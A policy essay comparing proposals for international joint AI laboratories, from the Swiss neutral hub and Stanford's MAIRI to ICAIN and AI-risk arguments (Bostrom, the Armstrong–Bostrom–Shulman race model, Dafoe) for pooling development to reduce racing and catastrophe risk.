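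The proposed hub would have four functions. Its scientists would do basic research using many approaches to AI, including alternatives to deep learning. They would work with social scientists and humanities scholars to study the risks, from unsafe systems to automated decisions that nobody can explain. They would also advise the bodies that set rules for AI, so that a few powerful countries and companies did not write the rules alone. Finally, the hub would train master's and doctoral students, who would take what they learned to other organisations. It might also open branches in other regions to work on local problems.

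Fischer and Wenger's proposed hub resembled a pooled laboratory, since it would have recruited leading researchers and run its own research programme. Member states would have contributed according to their means, in money or in kind, and jointly owned computing equipment that none of them could provide alone. The hub could have been an autonomous organisation linked to the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and reported to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The United States, China and Russia would then have received regular reports on its work whether or not they joined.

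The hub would share its results with member states "as a collective good". That is narrower than CERN's duty to publish, though Fischer and Wenger also wanted AI to benefit as much of the world as possible. These two principles could conflict, and a state outside the hub would have needed to know which one applied.

Switzerland seemed a natural host because it was neutral, outside the EU and home to many UN bodies. Fischer and Wenger added that Switzerland had made a special effort to keep military research out of CERN. They also expected the hub to give Swiss companies and universities better international connections, and thought it might attract researchers who would otherwise go to Silicon Valley. These benefits gave the Swiss government a reason to fund the hub, but other governments had reason to question whether they would be subsidizing Swiss competitiveness.

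Fischer and Wenger anticipated that objection. They expected a "coalition of the willing" to start the hub, and they thought it vital that the founders include like-minded states from several regions. Otherwise, the hub might look like one region's attempt to get ahead, and other countries might stay away. The paper does not name any founding states or give a budget. It describes the plan as an outline for public debate.

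Others in Switzerland wanted Geneva to host a scientific UN panel on AI, which would be much cheaper. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019), a policy paper for the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, called for the government to support such a panel to assess the rise of AI. A panel of this kind needs no supercomputer and no agreement on who owns the results. The UN General Assembly agreed to create one in August 2025.

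### Could China and the United States both belong?

A ban on military research would have controlled what the hub's scientists worked on, but not how member states used the results, which was the main problem with including both powers. A better method for recognising objects in video could help a car avoid a pedestrian or a drone find a target. CERN seldom faces this difficulty. Fischer and Wenger recognised that AI has both civilian and military uses, but did not explain how the hub would handle a finding that a member's armed forces wanted.

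Their point about openness is a partial answer. If AI researchers publish their basic methods anyway, a joint laboratory gives a rival little that it could not already download. This argument was reasonable in 2019, but it has become less convincing because the leading American companies now keep many of their best methods secret. Open publication would also make the hub less valuable to the two powers, which could get the published research without joining.

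In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, published in early 2023, Fischer still called Switzerland a credible host for international research and governance. But she said that competition between the powers had made cooperation on AI, which her plan depended on, increasingly difficult, and she cited the chip controls as evidence.

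In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen trusted countries and territories unrestricted access to the best AI chips and limited most others, including Switzerland. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, the Swiss non-profit CH++ estimated the country's quota at about 16,500 chips for 2025 to 2027, and thought Switzerland's twenty largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. That would have left about 6,600 chips for everyone else, while the national supercomputer, Alps, already used 10,752.

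The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main limits took effect. Still, the episode raises doubts about the idea of a neutral host, because neutrality clearly did not earn Switzerland any special trust. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said he did not understand why his country was in the second category. A Tufts University academic told Swissinfo that Washington had favoured countries aligned with its interests and saw a neutral state outside NATO as potentially just as friendly to China. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ireland, which is also neutral and outside NATO, was among the eighteen favoured countries.

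A Swiss hub could have bought American chips only as long as Washington allowed it, and Washington would have had a strong reason to object to Chinese members using them. The hub might have managed with older chips or limited itself to research that needed little compute, but either choice would have made it less useful to the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power. A neutral laboratory could more plausibly have served countries aligned with neither, with individual American and Chinese scientists visiting when their governments permitted it.

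### Stanford's Multilateral AI Research Institute

The Stanford proposal grew out of American security policy. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States and its close partners set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). The commission wanted Congress to fund the work and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American agency for basic research, to lead it. In May 2022, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, which developed this recommendation into a plan.

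Christie Lawrence, one of the paper's eight authors, had worked on the original recommendation at the commission. Michael Sellitto and Andrew Grotto had handled cybersecurity policy in the White House, and Marietje Schaake had been a Dutch member of the European Parliament. The others included a law professor and a bioengineer. The group knew how the US government funds research, and much of the paper is about choosing a legal arrangement that Congress could approve quickly.

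MAIRI would have had a permanent laboratory at an established American university. The university would have hired the staff and managed the site, which would have saved years of building. Zhang and colleagues cited Stanford's particle accelerator laboratory as an example of successful cooperation between a university and the federal government. They did not propose Stanford as the host, though it would have been an obvious candidate.

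The laboratory would do basic and applied research. The paper's examples of basic research are designs that can connect distant parts of a long text or other input, and methods that learn from much less data. Applied work might include predicting earthquakes or helping health workers make cheaper diagnoses. A third group of projects would study how laws, audits and government purchasing affect the use of AI. The institute would also run conferences, fellowships and short residencies, partly for researchers who could not leave their jobs for long.

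Members would agree on common rules for data, privacy and intellectual property when they joined, so that new projects would not have to negotiate their own. Zhang and colleagues favoured open data and unclassified research, which would let foreign scientists take part without an American security clearance. But participants would have to disclose more about their affiliations than usual, undergo some background screening, and work only on computers approved in advance. These rules are more restrictive than CERN's but much looser than those of a weapons laboratory.

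### Who would pay and who would decide

The United States would pay to open MAIRI, and foreign governments would contribute later on a sliding scale, which they could do with money, staff, hardware or datasets. An operating fund would cover administration, while individual projects would raise most of their money from governments, universities, companies and foundations. Researchers would rent commercial cloud computing at first, and the institute would build its own facility as its funding grew. The paper gives no total cost.

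Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of institution that the United States already supported, and their sizes show how much the choice mattered:

| Model | Example | Scale of funding | Main drawback for MAIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research centre | NSF's national AI institutes | Up to $4 million a year each | Small grants limit what a centre can attempt |
| Federally funded research and development centre | SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford | $1.73 billion over five years | Slow to set up and tied to the US government |
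| Binational foundation | US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Grants paid from an endowment last increased in 1984 | Income may not keep up with research costs |

They recommended starting with a cooperative centre because NSF could set one up quickly and foreign governments could contribute easily. Once MAIRI had matured, the US government might convert it into a federally funded centre with more stable funding. SLAC, a centre of that type, received about $346 million a year, more than eighty times the maximum for one of the AI institutes. Starting with a cooperative centre therefore risked creating a very small laboratory and relying on a later Congress to enlarge it.

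The cooperative model had already worked across borders on a small scale. The Banff International Research Station in Canada hosts mathematics workshops with funding from the American, Canadian and Mexican governments. It received $10–12 million over five years, which is enough for meetings but would cover little of the cost of training large AI models.

Zhang and colleagues used CERN to show that countries can share expensive equipment, but it was not one of the three models, and they said that research on its scale was "beyond the scope" of what they envisaged for MAIRI. Their plan belongs with the calls for a CERN for AI mainly because several governments would have funded and governed a shared laboratory.

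However, the members would not have had equal power, because the US government would have chosen the founding partners and, at least initially, the chair. Members would have sat on a governing body that set broad priorities and decided whether to admit others, while an independent academic committee selected projects. This arrangement would have protected individual projects from politicians, but it did less to persuade foreign finance ministries to pay for an institute on American soil under an American chair. The binational foundations treated partners more equally, giving each country the same number of board members.

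### Like-minded members

Zhang and colleagues listed nine countries with which the United States already worked closely: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They said the list was not a recommendation, but it gives a good idea of the group they had in mind. All nine were later on the list of countries with unrestricted access to American chips, so MAIRI would have had far fewer problems with equipment than a Swiss hub with Chinese members.

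The paper gives practical reasons for starting with a small group of allies. Governments with similar values and laws could agree on data and intellectual property more easily, and having many founders would slow the negotiations. Partners should be committed to the institute as a whole, even if they had no special expertise in its first projects. A country that joined only to work on medical imaging might leave when the institute moved to another subject.

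Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* favoured starting with specific projects instead. A forum involving allied governments had discussed possible subjects in February 2022, including climate change, public health and ways to share data without exposing personal information. This approach avoids a long argument about a permanent institution, and governments can stop if a project fails. But each partnership has to set its own data and ownership rules, a problem that MAIRI's founding agreement was meant to solve.

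Neither approach would have done much to reduce rivalry with China. MAIRI's supporters wanted to help democracies compete with China, strengthen American leadership and show that technology built with respect for privacy and civil liberties could be as powerful and profitable as technology built without that respect. They quoted Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on the need to answer an "authoritarian counterrevolution". The Chinese government would have had good reason to see the institute as part of the competition, and Fischer and Wenger's warning about a select group trying to advance its own position fits MAIRI well.

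A club can still reduce rivalry among its members. France, Japan and the United States might stop paying for the same work three times, and their scientists could test a privacy method on data from several countries. Zhang and colleagues hoped that joint experiments would also help governments settle disagreements about regulation and data sharing. But these benefits concern countries that were unlikely to fight one another over AI. AI risk researchers argued separately for including the club's rivals.

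To support international research, Zhang and colleagues cited a Georgetown University analysis of publications from nine countries and the EU between 2010 and 2019. It found that work with foreign co-authors was more often highly cited, especially when authors came from four or more countries. China was one of the countries studied, and the analysis does not show that a club works better than an open laboratory. The pattern may also arise partly because strong scientists attract foreign partners more easily, so it does not prove that an institute would improve anyone's work.

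Fischer and Wenger expected like-minded states to join the Swiss hub first, so its early membership would probably have resembled MAIRI's. The proposals differed more in their intended eventual membership. The hub would in principle have been open to China from the beginning, whereas MAIRI could have admitted other states later if they accepted an agreement written around democratic values. Zhang and colleagues wanted MAIRI to support wider bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which brought governments together but did no AI research of its own.

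MAIRI had not been created by the end of 2022. Later European plans also restricted membership. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European CERN for AI with €35 billion for compute over three years and partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU. In December 2026, seven EU governments and the Commission announced a laboratory that also began with a small regional group.

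In 2019, Fischer and Wenger counted Switzerland's place outside the EU as an advantage. In 2025, Swissinfo reported that the country was not in concrete talks about joining or hosting the EU's planned CERN for AI. The Swiss AI researcher Andrea Rizzoli feared that the EU might exclude Switzerland for geopolitical reasons, as it already excluded non-members from some projects in areas such as cyber security.

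### The International Computation and AI Network

The Swiss government backed an international AI network rather than a laboratory. In January 2024, the foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. ETH Zurich (2024) named the other founders as the Swiss and Finnish supercomputing centres, the ELLIS research network and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects researchers across the continent. The two centres offered access to Alps and to LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland.

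ICAIN resembles the 2019 proposal in several ways. ETH Zurich was involved in both, and both aimed to stop a few companies and countries from controlling AI. Fischer and Wenger had also suggested regional projects in support of the UN's development goals, which is close to what ICAIN does. But neither ETH Zurich's announcement nor the foreign ministry (FDFA) article *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) mentions their paper. The ministry links ICAIN to its own digital foreign policy strategy for 2021 to 2024. The paper may have influenced Swiss officials, but there is no good evidence that it led to ICAIN.

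The two also work differently. Fischer and Wenger wanted an organisation with member states, a central laboratory and a programme of basic research. ICAIN is closer to a network of excellence. Researchers apply with a project, and ICAIN helps them find compute, data and experts they could not otherwise get. The researchers must make their results public and be open about their models and training data.

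According to CSC, the Finnish computing centre, the pilot projects included better weather prediction for African farmers, a smartphone tool for spotting plant diseases early, and AI models for humanitarian work. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted language models to help it interpret field notes and case files. Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI* explains that the organisation also needed to keep control of the data, because people in war zones talk to its staff in confidence.

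In September 2024 the UN favourably cited ICAIN as an example of shared AI resources. Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch Switzerland welcomed alternatives to the largest companies, but told Swissinfo that ICAIN should also work on making AI itself more sustainable and just. The foreign ministry said it did not want to control the network and planned to move it into an independent legal entity.

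By July 2025, ICAIN's organisers were calling it a CERN for AI. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that Professor Mary-Anne Hartley made the comparison at a session in Geneva, describing a decentralised network working on climate and agriculture, health and humanitarian aid, and education. ICAIN was also helping to connect researchers elsewhere with Switzerland's openly released language model. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a partnership in which AI Singapore would use the model to develop AI for Southeast Asia. Developers there could adapt it to their languages without paying to train a large model from scratch.

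According to the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme, ICAIN still connects it with the UN and other international organisations. ICAIN's representative Katharina Frey helped run a workshop in 2026 to prepare for the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

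The network has not yet had to persuade two rival powers to share computers, which is the hardest part of Fischer and Wenger's plan. Its founders came from Switzerland, Finland, a wider European research network and Africa. None represented the United States or China, although Alps runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. The network has given African researchers access to computers they could not afford.

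## Joint development as a safety measure: proposals from AI risk researchers

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI had their own reason to consider a joint laboratory. Developers who merged would be under less pressure to race and could take more time over safety. On this argument, a joint laboratory could be worth building even if its members would have made the same discoveries separately.

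### Bostrom's case for collaboration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for joint development as a safety measure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom thought the first project to build one might gain enough power to dominate all other projects, which would make the race unusually fierce.

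*Superintelligence 28*, a summary for an online reading group, lists the benefits Bostrom expected from collaboration. Developers would invest more in safety, share ideas about it and move more slowly, which would give everyone else time to respond. States would be less likely to fight over the lead. The gains would also reach more people, which Bostrom considered fair because a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone. Marcus also wanted AI to be a public good, but he was worried about who would own it rather than about human survival.

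Bostrom named three large scientific collaborations as precedents: the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and CERN, with its Large Hadron Collider. He thought they were imperfect guides because their members had joined mainly to share costs, though the space station was also meant to improve relations between Russia and the United States. A government that believes it can build superintelligence alone has much less reason to share. It may also fear that other members will take ideas from the joint laboratory and use them in a secret project at home.

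Bostrom illustrated the problem with two historical examples. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb with help from Britain and Canada but hid the project from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally. He concluded that states might need a close and trusting relationship before they could work together on anything so important to their security. A joint laboratory would therefore be easiest to form among countries whose rivalry is least dangerous.

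The laboratory Bostrom had in mind was much more like wartime Los Alamos than CERN. It would be tightly controlled, and its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through one carefully checked channel. He thought this level of security was almost unattainable in 2014, though better surveillance and lie detection might make it feasible later in the century.

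Nick Bostrom argued that an early agreement would be fairer, since nobody yet knew who would lead the race, but that few governments took the prospect of superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate. He did not ask governments to start building, but suggested that in the meantime people endorse a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

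### A race between five teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about competition into mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

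The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the other teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

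The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The teams are therefore in the same position and choose the same level of safety, so each has a one-in-*n* chance of winning.

Suppose there are five teams, *μ* is 1 and hostility is at its maximum of 1. All five start with a safety level of 0.5, and one considers cutting its own to 0.49. The cut raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to the team than losing, because the winner's AI has a 50% chance of working and a rival's success is worth nothing to the team. The expected gain is therefore about 0.005. However, the team would have won one race in five anyway, and in those races its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is one-fifth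 of 0.01, or 0.002, which is less than the gain, so the cut is worthwhile.

The other four teams make the same calculation, and all of them keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them at least as much as it gains. They stop at a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the teams settle at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

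Merging the teams lowers *n*. With *μ* still at 1, the formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Maximum hostility (*e* = 1) | Half that hostility (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |

When fewer teams compete, each is more likely to win and therefore to suffer from its own carelessness. If all the teams merged, the remaining team would have no rivals and so no reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge. They also listed joint projects, along with building trust and sharing technology, as ways to reduce hostility. A joint laboratory might therefore lower the risk in two ways, by reducing both the number of teams and the hostility between them.

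The teams could get the same benefit without merging. At the equilibrium with five teams, each team's expected payoff is only 0.04, a one-in-five chance of winning multiplied by a one-in-five chance that the AI works. If all five took full precautions, their chances of winning would stay the same, but each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.2. They would therefore all gain from a binding safety agreement if they could verify each other's compliance, and a merger is most useful when they can't verify it.

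The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. In the worked example, the risk then rises to about 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. Merging teams still reduces the risk in that example, but can increase it under other assumptions. If capability matters much more than caution (*μ* = 6), hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 0.5 per cent with five teams and 2 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

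### What the result depends on

The model is useful mainly for showing which assumptions make a merger worthwhile. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured hostility or *μ* for any real developer.

The most important assumption behind these proposals is that the first team to finish wins everything. In a comment in *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, gradual process. Progress has been fairly gradual so far, and a handful of companies share the lead. That weakens the case for a single secret laboratory, although a faster and more decisive stage could still come.

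The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. Brundage doubted this too, because customers may prefer safer products and some systems may need to be safe to work well with people. A company selling a medical chatbot, for example, has a commercial reason to stop it inventing drug doses. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that its customers have never seen and would not trace back to it.

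In the model, a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk. If real accidents were like that, other countries would have less reason to pay for a joint laboratory. Shared harm is a much more realistic assumption for a loss of control over a very powerful AI than for a crash involving one company's driverless car.

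Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, modelled a contest in which every team has to invest in research but only the winner collects the prize. They found that only the most competitive teams would take part, and they thought the number was unlikely ever to be very large. If so, a merger would involve only a few organisations, which should make it easier to negotiate.

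Researchers have since disagreed about how much fear of disaster restrains competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams still take some precautions unless capability counts for almost nothing. But in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race as if there were no danger, however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, persuading governments of it would achieve some of a joint laboratory's aims at much lower cost.

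Finally, the model treats a merged team as a single actor with a single goal. It does not cover how former rivals would agree on a director, divide the profits or stop one another from cheating. If they still distrusted each other, they might continue to race within the joint laboratory.

### Dafoe's questions and the Foresight paper

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the field that studies the institutions and rules under which people build and use AI. Dafoe, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, thought an AI race could be dangerous enough that researchers urgently needed to find ways to avoid or end one. He described four kinds of international body that might help.

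The most modest international body that Dafoe described would set safety standards. He considered this almost certainly worth pursuing, because states cannot tell whether a rival is complying until they agree on what compliance means. A stronger body would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and an even stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious, which he called the "Atomic Development Authority" model, would develop the technology. It would have a monopoly on strategically important AI and be largely outside the control of the great powers.

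That last model is a joint laboratory with powers CERN has never had. Dafoe asked whether great powers would ever give up enough control, what might persuade them to, and how to keep such a body competent and well motivated, but he did not propose building one. He also raised the possibility that preventing extreme risks would require either centralised control over AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects, and asked which arrangements would infringe least on people's freedom.

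Dafoe tentatively predicted that states would be more likely to cooperate if they saw large shared risks, trusted one another, agreed on what a deal should contain, could quickly verify compliance, had little to lose if others cheated, and had little to gain from cheating themselves. He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about shared risks and trust, partly because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races. This view was reasonable in August 2018 but has not held up well.

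The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, held a meeting that year on coordination between great powers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. In the resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2018) mentioned a "CERN for AI" in a single sentence. They thought talking about the common good instead of a race could encourage cooperation, as it had for CERN and ITER, but warned this might not be enough to "counteract the strong incentives to compete".

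Duettmann and colleagues gave a good reason for that doubt by comparing AGI with the International Space Station. Countries join the station because a joint project can outspend anyone who stays out, and because hardly anyone can afford to go into space alone. They thought it unlikely but possible that even a small group could acquire the means to build AGI, which would make a coalition less attractive. The rising cost of compute has since weakened this argument.

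The white paper also cites a 2017 survey that found 45 projects aiming to build AGI. Just over half were in the United States, and almost all of the others were in countries allied with it. A club of allies like the one Stanford later proposed could have included most of these projects, but it would have left out China and Russia, the countries that people at the meeting most wanted to include.

Duettmann and colleagues recommended that states cooperate early on specific problems with lower stakes, to set precedents for harder negotiations. They also reported a more ambitious proposal by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), who wanted leading industrial nations to collaborate on developing AGI and making it safe. A "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the UN would govern the work, and a global task force might monitor and enforce safety rules. This was closer to a proposal for joint development than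 anything Dafoe or Duettmann and colleagues recommended.

### Speeding up the danger

A joint laboratory might create dangerous capabilities sooner, because it would pool money, researchers and compute from several projects and reduce duplicated work. Bostrom expected collaboration to slow development because the participants would no longer be in a hurry. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on why the members joined. A government that funded the laboratory to overtake the United States would not want it to give up its lead for extra testing.

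The effect of joint development also depends on what happens to existing developers. Brundage later set out his own "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but was unsure whether to keep the name, since different designs could have very different results. One of the choices he listed was whether the project would consolidate AI development or operate alongside the companies already doing it. In the race model, consolidation lowers the number of teams, while a laboratory that joined the existing companies would add one, turning the five-team race into a six-team race.

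Some people think even full consolidation would fail. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a joint laboratory to a group of alchemists, who can no more turn lead into gold together than one can alone. This criticism challenges the race model's assumption that a team can always make its AI safe if it is willing to work more slowly. If nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, removing the pressure to hurry does not by itself provide a way to do it.

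The best reply to the alchemist objection is that joint development might give researchers time to look for a safety method. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers a method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is working. A developer with a rival close behind could lose the lead by spending those six months on safety, but a laboratory with no close rival could spend them and stay ahead. This reply works only if such a method can be found and the laboratory's managers are willing to wait even if the work takes six years.

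### Concentrating power

If the laboratory succeeded, whoever controlled it might control the most powerful technology in the world. Bostrom argued that a broad collaboration was still safer in this respect than a small project, because each sponsor would insist on a share of the benefits, more outsiders would have friends or relatives inside, and the public could supervise it more easily. Dafoe wanted any powerful AI institution to resist both totalitarian takeover and oppression by a majority. His models were elections, independent courts and the division of power, which have worked in some countries and failed in others.

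States would therefore care far more about the voting rules than they do at CERN, where losing a vote may mean accepting a different detector. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its nuclear monopoly and put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. As Bostrom recounts, the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their veto on the subject, and Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. In a similar AI laboratory without vetoes, states that expect to be outvoted would have reason to stay out, but vetoes would let any large member block a safety rule it disliked.

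Whether to centralise is a question for AI governance as well as research. In 2020 Cihon, Maas and Kemp published *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, which drew on history for lessons on how to design governance institutions. The choice would matter more if one body handled both research and regulation, because the organisation judging whether an AI was safe would also want to finish building it. It would be wiser for governments to give the research to one body and the power to stop it to another, much as many countries separate nuclear operators from inspectors.

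### Rivals outside and leaks from inside

A laboratory that includes most developers still faces a risk from the rest. In the worked example, if four of the five teams merged and one stayed outside, the risk would be 50 per cent. That is probably too pessimistic, because the merged team in this version of the model is no more capable than the outsider. In another version, everyone's capability is public and the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At maximum hostility, a lead of 0.5 produces a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 produces complete safety. Bostrom similarly thought a well-funded joint project could expect to beat rivals that had to stay small and secret.

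Keeping that lead requires the laboratory to work reasonably fast, which international projects often fail to do. One software developer in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* cited the troubles of fusion research and predicted that a multinational team would deliver late, over budget and with many bugs. He suggested that a small core team should write the software in one place while teams from elsewhere studied it for flaws. Inspectors from rival countries would have every reason to find mistakes and would learn enough to notice if the core team was misleading them, but they would also learn enough to build their own version.

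States could ban similar work everywhere else instead of relying on a lead. The alchemy page argues that a joint laboratory would need such a ban in any case to have enough time. The ban would be hard to enforce. Duettmann and colleagues noted that satellites can spot rocket sites and nuclear plants, while a dangerous AI project may look just like a harmless one. Large computing centres are easier to find than they expected in 2018, but it is still hard to tell from above what runs inside them. A joint laboratory might make the ban easier to accept, because a country that gave up its own project would get a share of the common one.

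Leaks are harder to prevent in a joint laboratory than in a national one because every member country sends staff who may later return home. Copying ITER's system of in-kind contributions would increase the risk by spreading the most sensitive work across several countries. Stolen ideas are less useful to someone who lacks the computers to apply them, but a stolen copy of a finished model is much more dangerous because running a model takes far less compute than training one.

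### Why CERN's publication rule does not fit

CERN must publish its results, but a laboratory meant to contain a dangerous technology could not do so without giving that technology to everyone it was trying to stay ahead of. This was less of a problem for the Swiss and Stanford planners, because they expected most of the research to be fairly ordinary science.

Bostrom explained in his paper on openness that if developers publish their algorithms and code, more of them can work near the frontier, and they differ mainly in compute and data. The leader then cannot pause, or use a safety method that slows its AI, without being overtaken. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. In the version of the race model with public capabilities and maximum hostility, if a joint laboratory's publications shrink its lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the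 risk of disaster rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

Bostrom thought that more openness would probably do some good in the near term, by spreading useful techniques and speeding up research. It would also make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He therefore did not conclude that secrecy was always better. Secrecy also makes hiring harder, because talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish. A joint laboratory that isolated its staff and kept their names off papers would struggle to hire the researchers ELLIS's founders had found so hard to keep in Europe.

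His compromise was that an AI project could publish its safety methods and goals, let outsiders contribute to its safety work and supervise its plans, and keep its source code and most powerful techniques private. This division is hard to make in practice, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a competitor. A joint laboratory that did only safety research could avoid this problem and publish nearly everything, as CERN does. But just as many companies and governments would still be racing to build the most capable systems.

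## Safety, competitiveness or openness: what each proposal was for

The plans from European institutions and research networks were mainly about competitiveness. Marcus wanted scientific progress, Fischer and Wenger wanted less rivalry between states, and Bostrom wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Openness was usually a secondary aim. The meaning of "safety" ranged from testing driverless cars to ensuring humanity's survival.

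### How to identify the main aim

Most of these proposals list several aims without ranking them, so readers have to infer the ranking from the problem each proposal starts from, what the funding was for and what would have counted as success. The last two deserve more weight, because anyone can mention safety or the public good in an introduction without planning to spend anything on it.

CLAIRE was fairly clearly meant to make Europe more competitive. Hoos and colleagues were responding to Europe's low investment in AI and its loss of researchers. They wanted money for a hub, fellowships and joint projects. Their goal was for European research to be among the best in the world, and they wanted to act quickly "to maximise retention of critical AI talent in Europe". Human-centred AI was also one of the three parts of their vision, but by their standards, fair and explainable AI would not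 have been enough if Europe had no leading researchers.

The ELLIS signatories wanted Europe to do the best basic research and to gain jobs and economic growth from it. In a later position paper, ELLIS added "European technological sovereignty" to these aims.

Humane AI is the hardest to classify because its supporters described it inconsistently. In slides posted by a Japanese research institute, Slusallek said the mission was to speed up the development and use of AI for the benefit of all humans and the environment. In the EU's CORDIS project database, the consortium promised "competitive advantages to European industry and substantial benefits to society". The benefits listed in the project's Research.fi summary include a "substantial return on investment" and much wider use of AI across the economy. On balance, competitiveness comes first, but applicants for EU money had good reason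 to emphasise it. The founders of ELLIS and CLAIRE were also asking governments to pay, so their texts are better evidence of what they thought would persuade officials than of what they cared about most.

The table compares the main proposals on the same questions. Bostrom's book came out before 2017, but it contains the fullest safety argument for pooling research.

| Year and author | Members | Facility | Money asked for | Main aim | Secondary aim | What "safety" meant |
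|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Bostrom | Broad international coalition | Closed, high-security laboratory | None | Preventing a catastrophe caused by a race | Sharing the gains widely | Keeping a superintelligence from causing a disaster |
| 2017, Marcus | Worldwide | Laboratory with one research mission | None stated | Scientific progress | AI as a public good | Not a reason for the laboratory |
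| 2018, Slusallek (Humane AI) | European research groups and companies | Shared research platform | €100 million a year for ten years | Competitiveness and wider use of AI | Human-centred AI | Testing driverless cars; explainable systems |
| 2018, ELLIS | Willing European countries and Israel | Institutes in several countries | About €100 million per institute, plus up to €30 million a year | Competitiveness and retaining talent | Open basic research | Not mentioned |
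| 2018, CLAIRE | All of Europe | Network with a central hub for visitors | About €10 billion over at least ten years | Competitiveness and retaining talent | Human-centred AI | Trustworthy AI; value alignment; limits on human-level AI |
| 2019, Fischer and Wenger | Any state | Neutral laboratory in Switzerland | None stated | Less rivalry between states | Wider access to AI | Avoiding accidents with immature systems |
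| 2020, European Commission | EU states; others unclear | One "lighthouse centre", largely undefined | No separate sum | Competitiveness and attracting talent | Coordinating scattered research centres | Mainly a matter for regulation |
| 2022, Zhang and colleagues | United States and like-minded countries | Laboratory at an American university | No total | Competitiveness of democracies | AI that respects civil liberties | Protection from surveillance, bias and loss of privacy |

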